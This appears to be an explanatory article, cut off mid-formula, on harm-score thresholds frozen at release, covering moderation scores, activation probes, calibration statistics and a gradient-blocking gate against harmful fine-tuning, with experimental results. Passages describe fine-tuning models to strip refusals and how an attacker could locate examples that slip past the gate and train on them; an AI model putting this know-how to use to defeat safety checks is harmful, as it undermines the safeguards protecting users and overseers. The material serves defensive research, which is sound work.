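# Harm-detection thresholds fixed at release, and whether they hold after fine-tuning and on unseen harmful prompts

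## What is a harm threshold, and what does it mean to freeze it at release?

Companies that run language models want to stop some requests, such as a request for working malware, but the software they use to detect them rarely gives a plain yes or no. It computes a harm score for each input, a number meant to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. The harm threshold is the score at which the system acts, by refusing, alerting a reviewer or sending the input to a slower and more careful check. Freezing the threshold at release means choosing it once, before the model goes out to users, and not changing it afterwards, regardless of what users send or how the model changes.

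OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, documents one such score. The service takes text or an image and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. A higher number means more confidence that the input belongs in the category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film gets about 0.86 for violence and about 0.001 for harassment. The service also returns OpenAI's yes-or-no flag, but developers can use the scores to build their own policy.

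Other detectors use the model's internal states. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). These lists, called activations, carry information about the content of the prompt. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on them. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a list by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages the sums over the tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every conversation with a second language model of similar size could double the cost, whereas a probe uses activations the model has already computed.

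### Ten prompts and three cut-offs

The table below uses made-up scores, where higher means more harmful. The last three columns show which prompts a system would flag if it acted on every score at or above the cut-off.

| Prompt | Harmful? | Score | Cut-off 0.75 | Cut-off 0.60 | Cut-off 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware that locks a hospital's files | yes | 0.88 | flag | flag | flag |
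| Get me into my neighbour's email account | yes | 0.79 | flag | flag | flag |
| How does ransomware get into a hospital network? | no | 0.74 | | flag | flag |
| Write a text that looks like my bank's and asks for a PIN | yes | 0.68 | | flag | flag |
| Forge a prescription for strong painkillers | yes | 0.63 | | flag | flag |
| Check my own login page for security holes | no | 0.52 | | | flag |
| For my novel, have the chemist explain how he makes nerve gas | yes | 0.41 | | | flag |
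| How do I kill a stuck process on Linux? | no | 0.30 | | | |
| Why is the sky red at sunset? | no | 0.17 | | | |
| Translate a birthday card into Polish | no | 0.05 | | | |

At a threshold of 0.60, the system flags four of the five harmful prompts, so its true-positive rate is 80%. This is also called the harmful block rate when flagged prompts are blocked. The system also flags one of the five harmless prompts, the question about how ransomware spreads, so its false-positive rate is 20% and its safe pass rate, the share of harmless prompts it lets through, is 80%. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 flags every harmful prompt, but raises the false-positive rate to 40% and reduces the safe pass rate to 60%. Raising it to 0.75 lets every harmless prompt through, but flags only two of the five harmful ones. The true-positive and false-positive rates at a given threshold are together called the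 detector's operating point.

Researchers often report a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random harmful input ranks as more harmful than a random harmless one. The table has 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmless ransomware question ranks above three harmful prompts, and the harmless login-page request ranks above one, so 21 of the 25 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. A perfect ranking would give 1, and a random ranking would give about 0.5. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so the AUROC is the same for all three thresholds.

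AUROC is therefore a good way to compare detectors but a poor way to check a frozen threshold. Suppose every score in the table rises by 0.10. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the login-page request now scores 0.62, so a threshold still set at 0.60 flags two harmless prompts in five instead of one. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) make the general point that if a change to the model moves all scores by an equal amount, AUROC stays the same even though harmless prompts may cross the threshold.

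Harmful requests are also rarer in real traffic than in the table. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, then 100,000 prompts contain 100 harmful ones, and a detector with a true-positive rate of 80% flags 80 of them. A false-positive rate of 20% would add 19,980 false alarms, and even a rate of 1% would add 999. This is why developers of deployed detectors aim for false-positive rates of 1%, 0.1% or lower, and why small changes in that rate matter.

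### Setting it on harmful samples or on harmless ones

A developer can set the threshold by choosing what share of a set of harmful samples to catch. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a score where low means harmful, the reverse of the table's. It sorts the scores of *n* harmful samples from lowest to highest, picks a target block rate *b*, and uses the score at position *bn*, rounded up, as the threshold. With 200 samples and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 190th lowest score. The main experiments use a target of 100%, so the threshold is the highest score among the harmful samples.

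This fixes only the block rate on those samples. The number of harmless inputs wrongly blocked depends on where those inputs lie relative to the threshold. Huang and colleagues tried the 100% rule on two models, with harmful examples from three public collections. For two of the collections, every harmless sample still passed. For BeaverTails, the hardest of the three, 79% of harmless samples passed on Qwen3-14B and 69% on Llama-3.1-8B.

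The alternative is to start from harmless samples and fix the share of false alarms. Shire and Kim use the smallest cut-off that flags no more than 1% of their harmless calibration prompts. With 1,000 such prompts the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, and with 5,000 near the fiftieth. The share of harmful prompts caught can still vary. In the table above, any cut-off higher than 0.52 and no higher than 0.74 flags exactly one harmless prompt, but a cut-off at the bottom of that range catches four harmful prompts and one at the top catches two. Across Shire and Kim's 18 test cases, before any model had changed, thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts caught between 37% and 83% of the harmful ones. AUROC was above 0.90 in every case, including the one with 37%.

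Whether to set a threshold by the share of attacks it catches or by the share of ordinary traffic it flags depends on which error is worse, and one system can use both methods. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage filter that Anthropic built for its Claude models. The first classifier uses little compute and screens everything, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's own red-teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to break the safeguards). A flag at this stage sends the conversation to a stronger classifier instead of refusing it, so a false alarm uses only extra computing time. About 10% of traffic is sent on. A flag from the second classifier does lead to refusal, and its threshold is set so that, on its own, it flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

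Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use both harmful and harmless samples to set the threshold for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms therefore lowers the average only if it reduces missed attacks by more than ten points. On test prompts of these two kinds, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones and missed 8.6% of the attacks. They report that the findings informed the misuse probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. This is about as close as the public record comes to a documented deployment with a threshold chosen on validation data, though their statement covers the method and not the particular cut-off in production.

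### Build, calibration and test sets

All of these procedures start with samples the developer has at release, here called the reference set. The build set is the part the developer uses to construct the detector, for example the prompts used to train a probe. The calibration set is the part the developer uses to choose the threshold (machine-learning papers often call it validation data). A test set has to exclude samples used for either purpose.

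The table shows the reason for the separation. If the cut-off is set at 0.41, the lowest harmful score, the rule for choosing it guarantees a 100% block rate on those five harmful prompts. That rate therefore can't be used to predict whether a sixth harmful prompt would be blocked. The build set has a similar problem, since a classifier usually does better on the examples used to build it than on new ones.

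Shire and Kim build each probe on a pool of 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, then calibrate on a separate set of 1,000 or 5,000 harmless prompts and test on 4,000 or 10,000 others. They checked that no prompt text appears in more than one set, but found eight pairs that matched when they ignored capital letters and spacing. Kramár and colleagues also change the topic between sets. Their harmless validation prompts have nothing to do with programming, while their harmless short test prompts are all about it. This is a harder test of a threshold than using new prompts similar to the validation set.

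### Fine-tuning, and fine-tuning for harm

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software compares the model's output with the desired output, computes how a small change to each weight would affect the error (the gradient), and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning repeats this process on a trained model with far fewer examples, to teach it a task or a style.

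Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, the setting Shire and Kim use, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices with 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% as many.

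Harmful fine-tuning uses the same tools to remove a model's refusals. The attacker trains the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B on only 100 harmful examples from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and adjusted only its last five layers. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, rose from 0.01 to 0.74 for this model and from 0.04 to 0.55 for Qwen3-14B. Because they trained and tested on the same dataset, the figures show how quickly a model learns the answers it is trained on and are weaker evidence about harmful requests in general.

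### Where a frozen threshold sits

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A threshold included in such a release is frozen in the strictest sense, because the developer can't change it in downloaded copies and doesn't see the prompts users send or the fine-tuned versions they make. Huang and colleagues design for this situation by inserting a gate into the released weights. The gate leaves the model's answers unchanged but blocks the training signal from inputs that score as harmful. They fix the gate's threshold before release and rule out retuning it afterwards. They also assume that an attacker can't easily remove the gate.

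Other models run only on the developer's own servers, where the threshold is kept alongside the model in software the developer controls. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes on Claude's internal activity to flag potential misuse in real time. Cunningham and colleagues had run a probe-based system in a shadow deployment, which scored live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on it, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

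A company in this position can reset its threshold at any time, and it is hard to establish how often companies fail to do so. Shire and Kim study a hosted model that changes while its probe and threshold stay fixed, but they say this is an assumption, not an observation of any deployed system. A threshold could also end up frozen without anyone deciding to freeze it. In its guide, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation scores and warns that policies built on those scores may need recalibration. A developer who wrote "block above 0.5" into an application and then moved on to other work has frozen the threshold, perhaps without meaning to.

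### Three kinds of change

Whether a threshold fixed at release holds up is really three questions, because three different things can change after the developer picks the number.

The mildest change is that new prompts arrive from the same source as the calibration set. If the old and new prompts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when someone draws them all at random from one pool, the calibration set is a fair sample of future prompts. The only remaining error is sampling error, and we can use probability theory to calculate how large it is for a given number of samples.

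Prompts can also come from a different benchmark, be in another language, be much longer, or use a new trick to disguise a request. Calculations on the old samples can't bound the error in these cases, because the new prompts' scores may bear no relation to the old ones. The effect appears even on harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated one of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on Anthropic's production traffic it happened to refuse less, 0.038%.

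Finally, the model can change while the prompts stay the same. A probe's score depends on the model's activations, so the same prompt can score differently after the model is fine-tuned, replaced with a newer version, or compressed by storing its weights less precisely. Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) isolates this change by training probes on a base model, freezing them, and testing them on compressed or fine-tuned versions of the model. Its main measure is the change in AUROC, which leaves largely open how a fixed cut-off would perform.

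An attacker who fine-tunes a released model for harm can cause more than one of these changes at once. They choose the training examples, which can be unlike anything in the developer's reference set, and each training step that isn't blocked changes the model that produces the next score.

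## How can a threshold inside released weights block harmful training?

Each fine-tuning step runs a training example forward through the model's layers, then passes the gradient back from the output. The software adjusts each layer's weights using the gradient that reaches that layer. If something near the output replaces the gradient with zeros, the earlier layers don't change, however large the error was.

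Huang and colleagues insert what they call a Unidirectional Safety Gate, which they compare to a diode. When an example scores as harmful, the signal passes forward through the gate as usual but doesn't come back. For any other example, the signal should pass freely in both directions. If the released model already answers 7% of harmful requests, the gate leaves that rate unchanged and is meant to keep fine-tuning from raising it.

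### What the provider releases and what the attacker controls

Huang and colleagues describe a partially protected open-weight release. The provider publishes the model and leaves most of its weights open to retraining, but they assume that one small component, which holds the gate and its threshold, stays in place. The attacker can see the whole architecture and chooses the data, optimiser and training software for all the other weights. The attacker has only one GPU with 80 GB of memory and around 100 harmful examples, and uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning on question-answer pairs. Huang and colleagues argue that an attacker with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model, so protecting the released one would matter less.

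Their formal problem statement also assumes that the provider's dataset includes the harmful examples on which the attacker will train. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which proposes general conditions that a defence of this type should meet, instead assumes that the defender doesn't have the attacker's samples, so a fair test uses separate examples for defence and attack. This difference strongly affects how to interpret the main results below.

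### Directions that the harmful examples leave empty

The gate scores the model's hidden state, here the activations of the last Transformer layer (the last of the model's repeated processing blocks). The activations for a token are a list of numbers, *h*, treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

To build the gate, the provider runs a set of harmful question-answer pairs through the model and collects their hidden states. It then looks for directions in which none of these states has any component. In symbols, a direction *p* qualifies if *hp* = 0 for every state *h* in the build set. All such directions together make up the common null space of the harmful examples. The provider collects a basis for it, meaning a minimal set of directions from which all the others can be put together, and writes these directions as the columns of a matrix *V*. The matrix that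 goes into the gate is

*W* = *VV*ᵀ,

where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. If the basis directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying a state by *W* keeps the part of it that lies in the null space and deletes the rest. For every harmful build state that leaves nothing, so *hW* = 0.

The harm score is the share of a state's length that survives this multiplication:

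*r*(*h*) = ‖*hW*‖ / ‖*h*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector (for an example with many tokens, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries). The ratio is 0 for a state made up entirely of directions that the build examples use and 1 for a state made up entirely of directions that they don't. A low score therefore counts as harmful. The formula itself contains nothing about harm, though. It measures how far a state departs from one particular collection of harmful examples, and anything sufficiently different from them gets a high score for whatever reason.

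As the provider adds examples, their states fill more directions, and in all six of Huang and colleagues' settings the exact null space disappeared before the build set reached 100 examples. The researchers therefore use the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the directions in which the build states have the least content. This makes *hW* very small for the harmful build states, but no longer zero.

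### The cubic layer and its inverse

Multiplying by *W* wouldn't block any training by itself. In a linear layer, one that only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, the gradient going back depends on the matrix and on the gradient coming in, but not on the input. Harmful and harmless examples would get the same treatment. Huang and colleagues need a layer whose gradient shrinks for particular inputs, and they use

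*O*(*h*) = ((*hW*)*h*ᵀ)*h*.

The layer is called cubic because *h* appears three times, so doubling the input multiplies the output by eight. The part in the outer brackets is a single number, *s* = *hWh*ᵀ. The layer's output is *s* times *h*, which points in the same direction as the input and differs only in length.

The gradient follows from the product rule. Suppose the gradient arriving from above is *G*. A small change in *h* affects the output in two ways, by changing the *h* at the end and by changing the multiplier *s*. Adding the two effects (and using the fact that *W* is symmetric) gives the gradient that leaves the layer at the bottom:

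*sG* + 2(*Gh*ᵀ)*hW*.

If *hW* = 0, the second term is zero. The first is also zero, because *s* is *hW* multiplied by *h*ᵀ. No gradient passes back to the layers below, regardless of *G*.

The cubic layer leaves the forward signal with the wrong length, so the rest of the model can't use it. Huang and colleagues therefore add an Inverse Adapter directly after the cubic layer, which restores the signal with a formula and needs no training. If the cubic layer's output is *y* = *sh*, then *yWy*ᵀ = *s*³, so taking the cube root recovers *s* and dividing *y* by *s* recovers *h*. They tested the adapter on 500 harmless samples in each of the six settings. The restored model's most likely next token matched the original's every time, and the relative error in the hidden states was below 0.3%. On 2,000 questions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, accuracy was the same with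 and without the added layers, at 66% for Qwen3-14B and 60% for Llama-3.1-8B.

For any single state, the cubic layer and the adapter can together restore the output or make the gradient vanish, but not both. When *hW* is exactly zero, *s* is also zero, so the cubic layer outputs zeros and the adapter can't recover *h*. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that exact zeros practically never occur with their approximate null space. But when *s* isn't zero, the two layers together return *h* exactly and leave the gradient unchanged, because on the way back the adapter enlarges it by as much as the cubic layer then shrinks it.

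That last step is a consequence of the chain rule and not a claim that Huang and colleagues make. They credit the cubic layer with the blocking and give a milder reason for needing something more, namely that rounding leaves tiny gradients which can grow again on the way back. Either way, their working version relies on an explicit rule. It computes *r*(*h*) for the training example, compares it with a threshold τ, and does one of two things:

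- if *r*(*h*) ≤ τ, it sets the gradient to zero
- if *r*(*h*) > τ, it lets the gradient through.

The adapter works only where the cubic layer's own gradient hasn't fully vanished, so the blocking in the reported experiments most likely comes from this comparison. The threshold is therefore much more important than it first appears from the mathematics.

### An example in three dimensions

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but three are enough to show how the rule behaves. Suppose the provider builds the gate from two harmful examples with hidden states (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.2, 0.7, 0). Together they span the plane of the first two coordinates. The only direction perpendicular to that plane is the third coordinate axis, so *V* is the single column (0, 0, 1)ᵀ, and *W* keeps the third number of any state and deletes the other two. The score is the absolute value of the third number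 divided by the length of the whole vector.

The provider keeps one more harmful example for calibration, with state (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). The state's length is √(0.81 + 0.16 + 0.01), or about 0.99, so the example's score is 0.1/0.99, or about 0.10. The provider sets the threshold at that score and releases the model.

| Hidden state | What it is | *r* | At a threshold of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | harmful, used to build *W* | 0 | blocked |
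| (0.2, 0.7, 0) | harmful, used to build *W* | 0 | blocked |
| (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | harmful, used to set the threshold | 0.10 | blocked |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.7) | safe | 0.70 | passes |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) | harmful, of an unfamiliar kind | 0.74 | passes |

The safe state passes because most of its length lies in a direction where the harmful examples have little of theirs. The last state is harmful but passes for the same reason, since it doesn't resemble the harmful examples that the provider had. It scores as slightly safer than the safe state.

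The two layers also cancel for the safe state. Its multiplier is *s* = 0.7² = 0.49, so the cubic layer turns the state into (0.245, 0.245, 0.343). The adapter computes 0.343², which is about 0.118, takes the cube root to get 0.49, and divides its input by that to recover (0.5, 0.5, 0.7). For the calibration state, *s* is only 0.01, so the cubic layer shrinks the state a hundredfold and the adapter enlarges it by the same factor.

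If the provider found the unfamiliar example in the last row before release and added it to the calibration set, blocking it would require a threshold of at least 0.74, which would also block the safe state at 0.70. To avoid that, the provider would have to add the example to the build set as well, which in this small space fills the last empty direction and leaves no null space. Real models have far more room, but raising the threshold can still block safe states, and adding examples to the build set can still shrink the null space.

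### Choosing the threshold

In symbols, the rule already described for harmful samples is

τ_b = *r*_⌈*bn*⌉,

where *r*₁ ≤ *r*₂ ≤ … ≤ *r*ₙ are the sorted scores of the reference samples, *b* is the target block rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the provider in the example calibrates on both the familiar state at 0.10 and the unfamiliar one at 0.74, a target of 50% gives a threshold of 0.10 and a target of 100% gives 0.74.

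Huang and colleagues call the 100% target of their main experiments a strict policy. Under this policy, the threshold is the largest ratio in the harmful reference set, which can include samples not used to build *W*. A single unusual sample can therefore determine the threshold. If 199 of 200 harmful samples score below 0.002 and the last one scores 0.004, the threshold is 0.004, and every harmless sample that scores between 0.002 and 0.004 loses its gradient.

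The intended calibration also includes a round of harmless fine-tuning before release. The thresholds in the next table come from the main experiments' 100% setting. Huang and colleagues describe them in an appendix as intermediate calibration results, not final release thresholds, so they are better read as a guide to scale than as recommended settings.

| Model | Harmful data | Threshold | Safe pass rate |
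|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | JailbreakBench | 0.00049 | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | HarmBench | 0.0021 | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | BeaverTails | 0.0036 | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench | 0.00044 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 0.0031 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 0.0046 | 69% |

These thresholds are much smaller than the 0.10 in the three-dimensional example. On Qwen3-14B with BeaverTails, the gate blocks a state only if less than about 0.4% of its length lies in the selected directions. For each model, the BeaverTails threshold is between seven and eleven times the JailbreakBench threshold, so a value tuned on one collection can't simply be reused on another.

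Huang and colleagues attribute the lower pass rates on BeaverTails to the difficulty of the data. This explanation has some support, since they find harmless samples from BeaverTails harder to separate from harmful ones than Alpaca's everyday instructions. The way the threshold was set may also have contributed. For JailbreakBench and HarmBench (which the paper spells HarmfulBench), the same 100 examples were used to build *W* and to set the threshold. *W* was chosen to make the scores of those examples small, so a very low threshold could cover all of them. For BeaverTails, 100 examples were used to build *W* and another 100 helped to set the threshold. Because *W* was not built from the second hundred, their scores would tend to push up the maximum that the threshold had to cover. The four perfect pass rates come from the four settings in which the threshold never had to cover a harmful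 example that was new to *W*. The experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the data.

For someone fine-tuning the model for an honest purpose, a safe pass rate of 69% means that 31% of such harmless examples contribute nothing to the training of the layers below the gate. How much this harms the finished model depends on which examples are blocked. If they resemble the rest, the user might not notice, but if they are the ones the user cares about, such as answers about drug overdoses for a poison helpline, the fine-tuning could fail at its main purpose. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing how well a protected model can still learn harmless tasks, which it calls trainability, by training the model on such tasks and comparing the result with an unprotected model. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond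 Condition Numbers*, do this for a defence without a gate. Their protected Llama-2-7B reached 93.5% on a sentiment task against 93.9% for the unprotected model, did better on sorting news articles (88.5% against 84.1%), and did worse on school mathematics (16.0% against 18.2%). A safe pass rate is a substitute for such a test that takes less work to measure.

### Attack success in six settings

To test resistance, Huang and colleagues took the five-layer attack that removes refusals from the unprotected models and ran it on models with the gate and on models with three other defences, all of which alter the weights before release so that harmful training makes less progress:

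- Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, a different team from the gate's, simulate a harmful training step while they are aligning the model and add a penalty that limits how much the step helps the attacker.
- RepNoise, from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, pushes the model's internal states for harmful text towards random noise, so that there is less left for an attacker to recover.
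- Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, move the model to a region where harmful examples produce only small gradients, and then give suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning itself.

The table gives attack success rates before and then after harmful training. A dash means Huang and colleagues didn't report a rate because the model's output had degraded too badly, for example into nonsense.

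| Model and harmful data | Before | No defence | Booster | RepNoise | Antibody | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmBench | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.09 | – | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 0.07 | 0.215 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.135 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
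| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.10 | – | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 0.035 | 0.78 | 0.435 | – | 0.07 | 0.035 |

With the gate, attack success is the same before and after training in all six rows. Antibody matches the gate on Qwen3-14B with JailbreakBench, does slightly better on Llama-3.1-8B, and does worse in the other four rows.

The methods aren't compared on quite equal terms, because the gate keeps a protected component after release and the others don't. Antibody has a further disadvantage here. Its second stage requires the provider to run the fine-tuning, but Huang and colleagues list it among methods that act before release, which would mean they used only its first stage. In Nguyen and colleagues' own tests of Antibody on Llama-2-7B, with one in five training examples harmful, 23.9% of answers to malicious prompts were harmful without the defence. Flattening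 the harmful gradients alone brought this to 13.0%, adding the weighting during fine-tuning brought it to 4.4%, and the complete method brought it to 1.2%.

RepNoise looks much weaker in Huang and colleagues' tests than in the paper that introduced it. In that paper, Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat with up to 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). The average harmfulness score stayed at or below 0.13 with RepNoise but reached 0.74 without it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, RepNoise kept attack success low in one of six settings, and on Qwen3-14B with BeaverTails both RepNoise and Booster did worse than no defence. How well defences of this kind work seems to depend heavily on the model and the details of the attack, so a single comparison at one learning rate is a weak basis for ranking them.

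*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* trains protected versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful data alone and varies the number of epochs, or passes through the data. With RepNoise, 13% of answers were harmful after 5 epochs, 16% after 20, 43% after 50 and 56% after 100. With BECON, the paper's own method, 1% were harmful after 5 epochs, 27% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

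*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* describes this difference as weak versus strong resistance. Resistance is weak if the attacker needs more training steps than they can run, and strong if no number of steps is enough. RepNoise and BECON offer weak resistance. The gate is meant to provide strong resistance, because a gradient of zero stays zero at any learning rate, even after a hundred epochs. But this holds only for examples that the gate blocks. An example just above the threshold passes with its full gradient, so the gate doesn't slow training on it.

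### Why attack success could hardly have changed

The six unchanged rows are weaker evidence that the frozen threshold holds than they appear, because most of that result follows from how Huang and colleagues set up the experiment. They state the parts of the set-up, but the argument that connects them is an inference.

In the JailbreakBench and HarmBench settings, the same 100 harmful examples were used to build the gate and set its threshold, and then as the attacker's training data. The BeaverTails settings used a larger reference set, which Huang and colleagues describe as covering the attacker's data. Under the strict policy, every example the attacker trained on therefore scored at or below the threshold and was gated before the attack began.

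The gate sat above the last Transformer layer, and the attack trained only the five layers directly beneath it. Any gradient had to pass through the gate to reach those layers, and the gate replaced it with zeros. Without a gradient, the layers don't change, so the same examples produce the same hidden states and scores at the next step, and the gate blocks them again. This repeats until training ends, leaving the model essentially unchanged. The optimiser, AdamW, can still shrink all weights very slightly at each step if the user turns on weight decay, which doesn't depend on the gradient.

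The reported figures fit this reading. Attack success is identical to the last digit before and after training, for example 0.035 on Llama-3.1-8B with BeaverTails. A defence that only resisted training would more likely show small changes, as the other three do.

The attack confirms that the gate works as built. The software computes the ratio, compares it with the threshold and stops the gradient inside models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and a coding mistake or rounding problem could have shown up here. The safe pass rates are also real findings, because the threshold was set from harmful samples alone, so the design didn't fix in advance where the harmless ones would fall. But once the threshold covers every example the attacker uses, the design leaves almost no way for attack success on those blocked examples to rise, so a low rate doesn't show whether the threshold would catch a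 harmful example that the provider had never seen.

An experiment could answer this by freezing the gate and then attacking with examples from outside the reference set. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests, for example, leaving one category of BeaverTails, such as animal abuse, out of the defence and using it as the attack. The *Antibody* paper uses separate harmful data for its simulated attacks and its defence, and Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise also works on kinds of harm left out of its training, provided they come from the same distribution as the rest. Huang and colleagues find that harmful BeaverTails samples not used to build *W* tend to have lower ratios than safe samples, but this measures only scores, and their main attack never depends on it.

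## What does blocking every reference sample say about the next one?

A gate that blocks every harmful sample the provider holds can still miss the next one. In the most favourable case, the next sample comes from the same source as the calibration set, the model hasn't changed since release, and the provider used none of the calibration samples to build the detector. The old and new samples are then exchangeable, so the chance of a miss depends only on the number of calibration samples.

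### One chance in n + 1

Suppose the provider uses the strict policy, in which low scores mean harmful and the threshold is the highest score among *n* harmful calibration samples. A new harmful sample escapes only if it scores higher than all *n* of them. Because the order of the samples carries no information, each of the *n* + 1 samples is equally likely to have the highest score. The new one therefore escapes with probability

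1/(*n* + 1).

That chance is one in five with four calibration samples and just under 1% with 100. Ties can only lower it, because the gate also blocks a sample that scores exactly at the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general inequality for tied scores.

This probability is an average over all the calibration sets that the provider might have drawn. The provider has only one, and it may be an unlucky one. Let *c* be the true block rate, the share of all harmful samples from the source that score at or below the threshold. For *c* to be no higher than some value *x*, all *n* calibration samples must have come from the lowest-scoring fraction *x* of the source. With independent draws, the probability of this is

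P(*c* ≤ *x*) = *x*ⁿ.

This is the Beta(*n*, 1) distribution. Its mean is *n*/(*n* + 1), which agrees with the first result. Marques (2023) proves a more general version in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* and calls the distribution universal because it depends only on the number of calibration samples and the target rate.

Solving *x*ⁿ = 0.05 for *x* gives a lower bound on the true block rate that holds for 95% of calibration sets. For *n* = 100, the bound is 0.05^(1/100), or 97.0%. To claim a block rate of at least *x* with 95% confidence, the provider needs *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *x*, which is 299 samples for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the required *n* is roughly 3 divided by the escape rate the provider can tolerate.

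| Calibration samples | Expected block rate | 95% lower bound | Expected escapes in 1,000 | Chance of blocking all of 100 new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.0% | 94.2% | 19.6 | 33% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 9.9 | 50% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 5.0 | 67% |
| 299 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 3.3 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 1.0 | 91% |
| 2,995 | 99.97% | 99.9% | 0.3 | 97% |

The last column comes from the same kind of counting. A batch of *m* new samples is blocked in full only if the highest of all *n* + *m* scores belongs to a calibration sample, which has probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). Huang and colleagues give their attacker about 100 examples. If these were new to a provider with 100 calibration samples, about one would go unblocked on average, and there would be an even chance of blocking them all. A 95% chance of blocking all 100 would require 1,900 calibration samples.

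If 10 of 1,000 harmful examples escape the gate, an attacker who controls the training software can find those 10 and train on them alone. The attacker only has to run each example through the model and check whether any gradient reaches the layers below the gate. The chosen examples are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, because the attacker picked them by score. Training on ten examples over many passes may be enough to weaken a model's refusals.

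### Targets below 100%

If the threshold is the *k*-th lowest of *n* calibration scores, a new sample is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 gaps around the sorted scores, and *k* of those gaps lie below the threshold. The expected block rate is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1), and the true block rate follows a Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution.

For a 95% target and 200 samples, Huang and colleagues' rule sets the threshold at the 190th lowest score, which gives an expected blocking rate of 190/201, or 94.5%, slightly below the target. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach error guarantees to the output of any model, corrects for this. Its split version, which keeps a separate calibration set, multiplies the target by *n* + 1 instead of the sample count *n* before rounding up. That gives the 191st score and an expected rate of 95.0%. For a target of 100%, the formula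 gives position *n* + 1, which doesn't exist, so no finite calibration set can guarantee that every new sample will be blocked.

An expected rate of 95% is an average over possible sets of reference samples, so the rate for any one set can be well below 95%. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, distinguishes this average guarantee from a tolerance region, which covers at least a stated share of the population with a stated confidence. Statisticians have built tolerance regions from sorted samples since the 1940s, and Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how to derive the guarantees for split conformal prediction from that older theory.

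Neyman-Pearson classification applies the same idea to detectors. It caps whichever error matters more, with a chosen confidence, and then makes the other error as small as possible. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a rule that works with any scoring method. For the gate, the error to cap would be a harmful sample that passes. If its rate must stay below α with confidence 1 − δ, the rule takes the smallest *k* for which

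Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − α)^*j* α^(*n* − *j*) ≤ δ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*,

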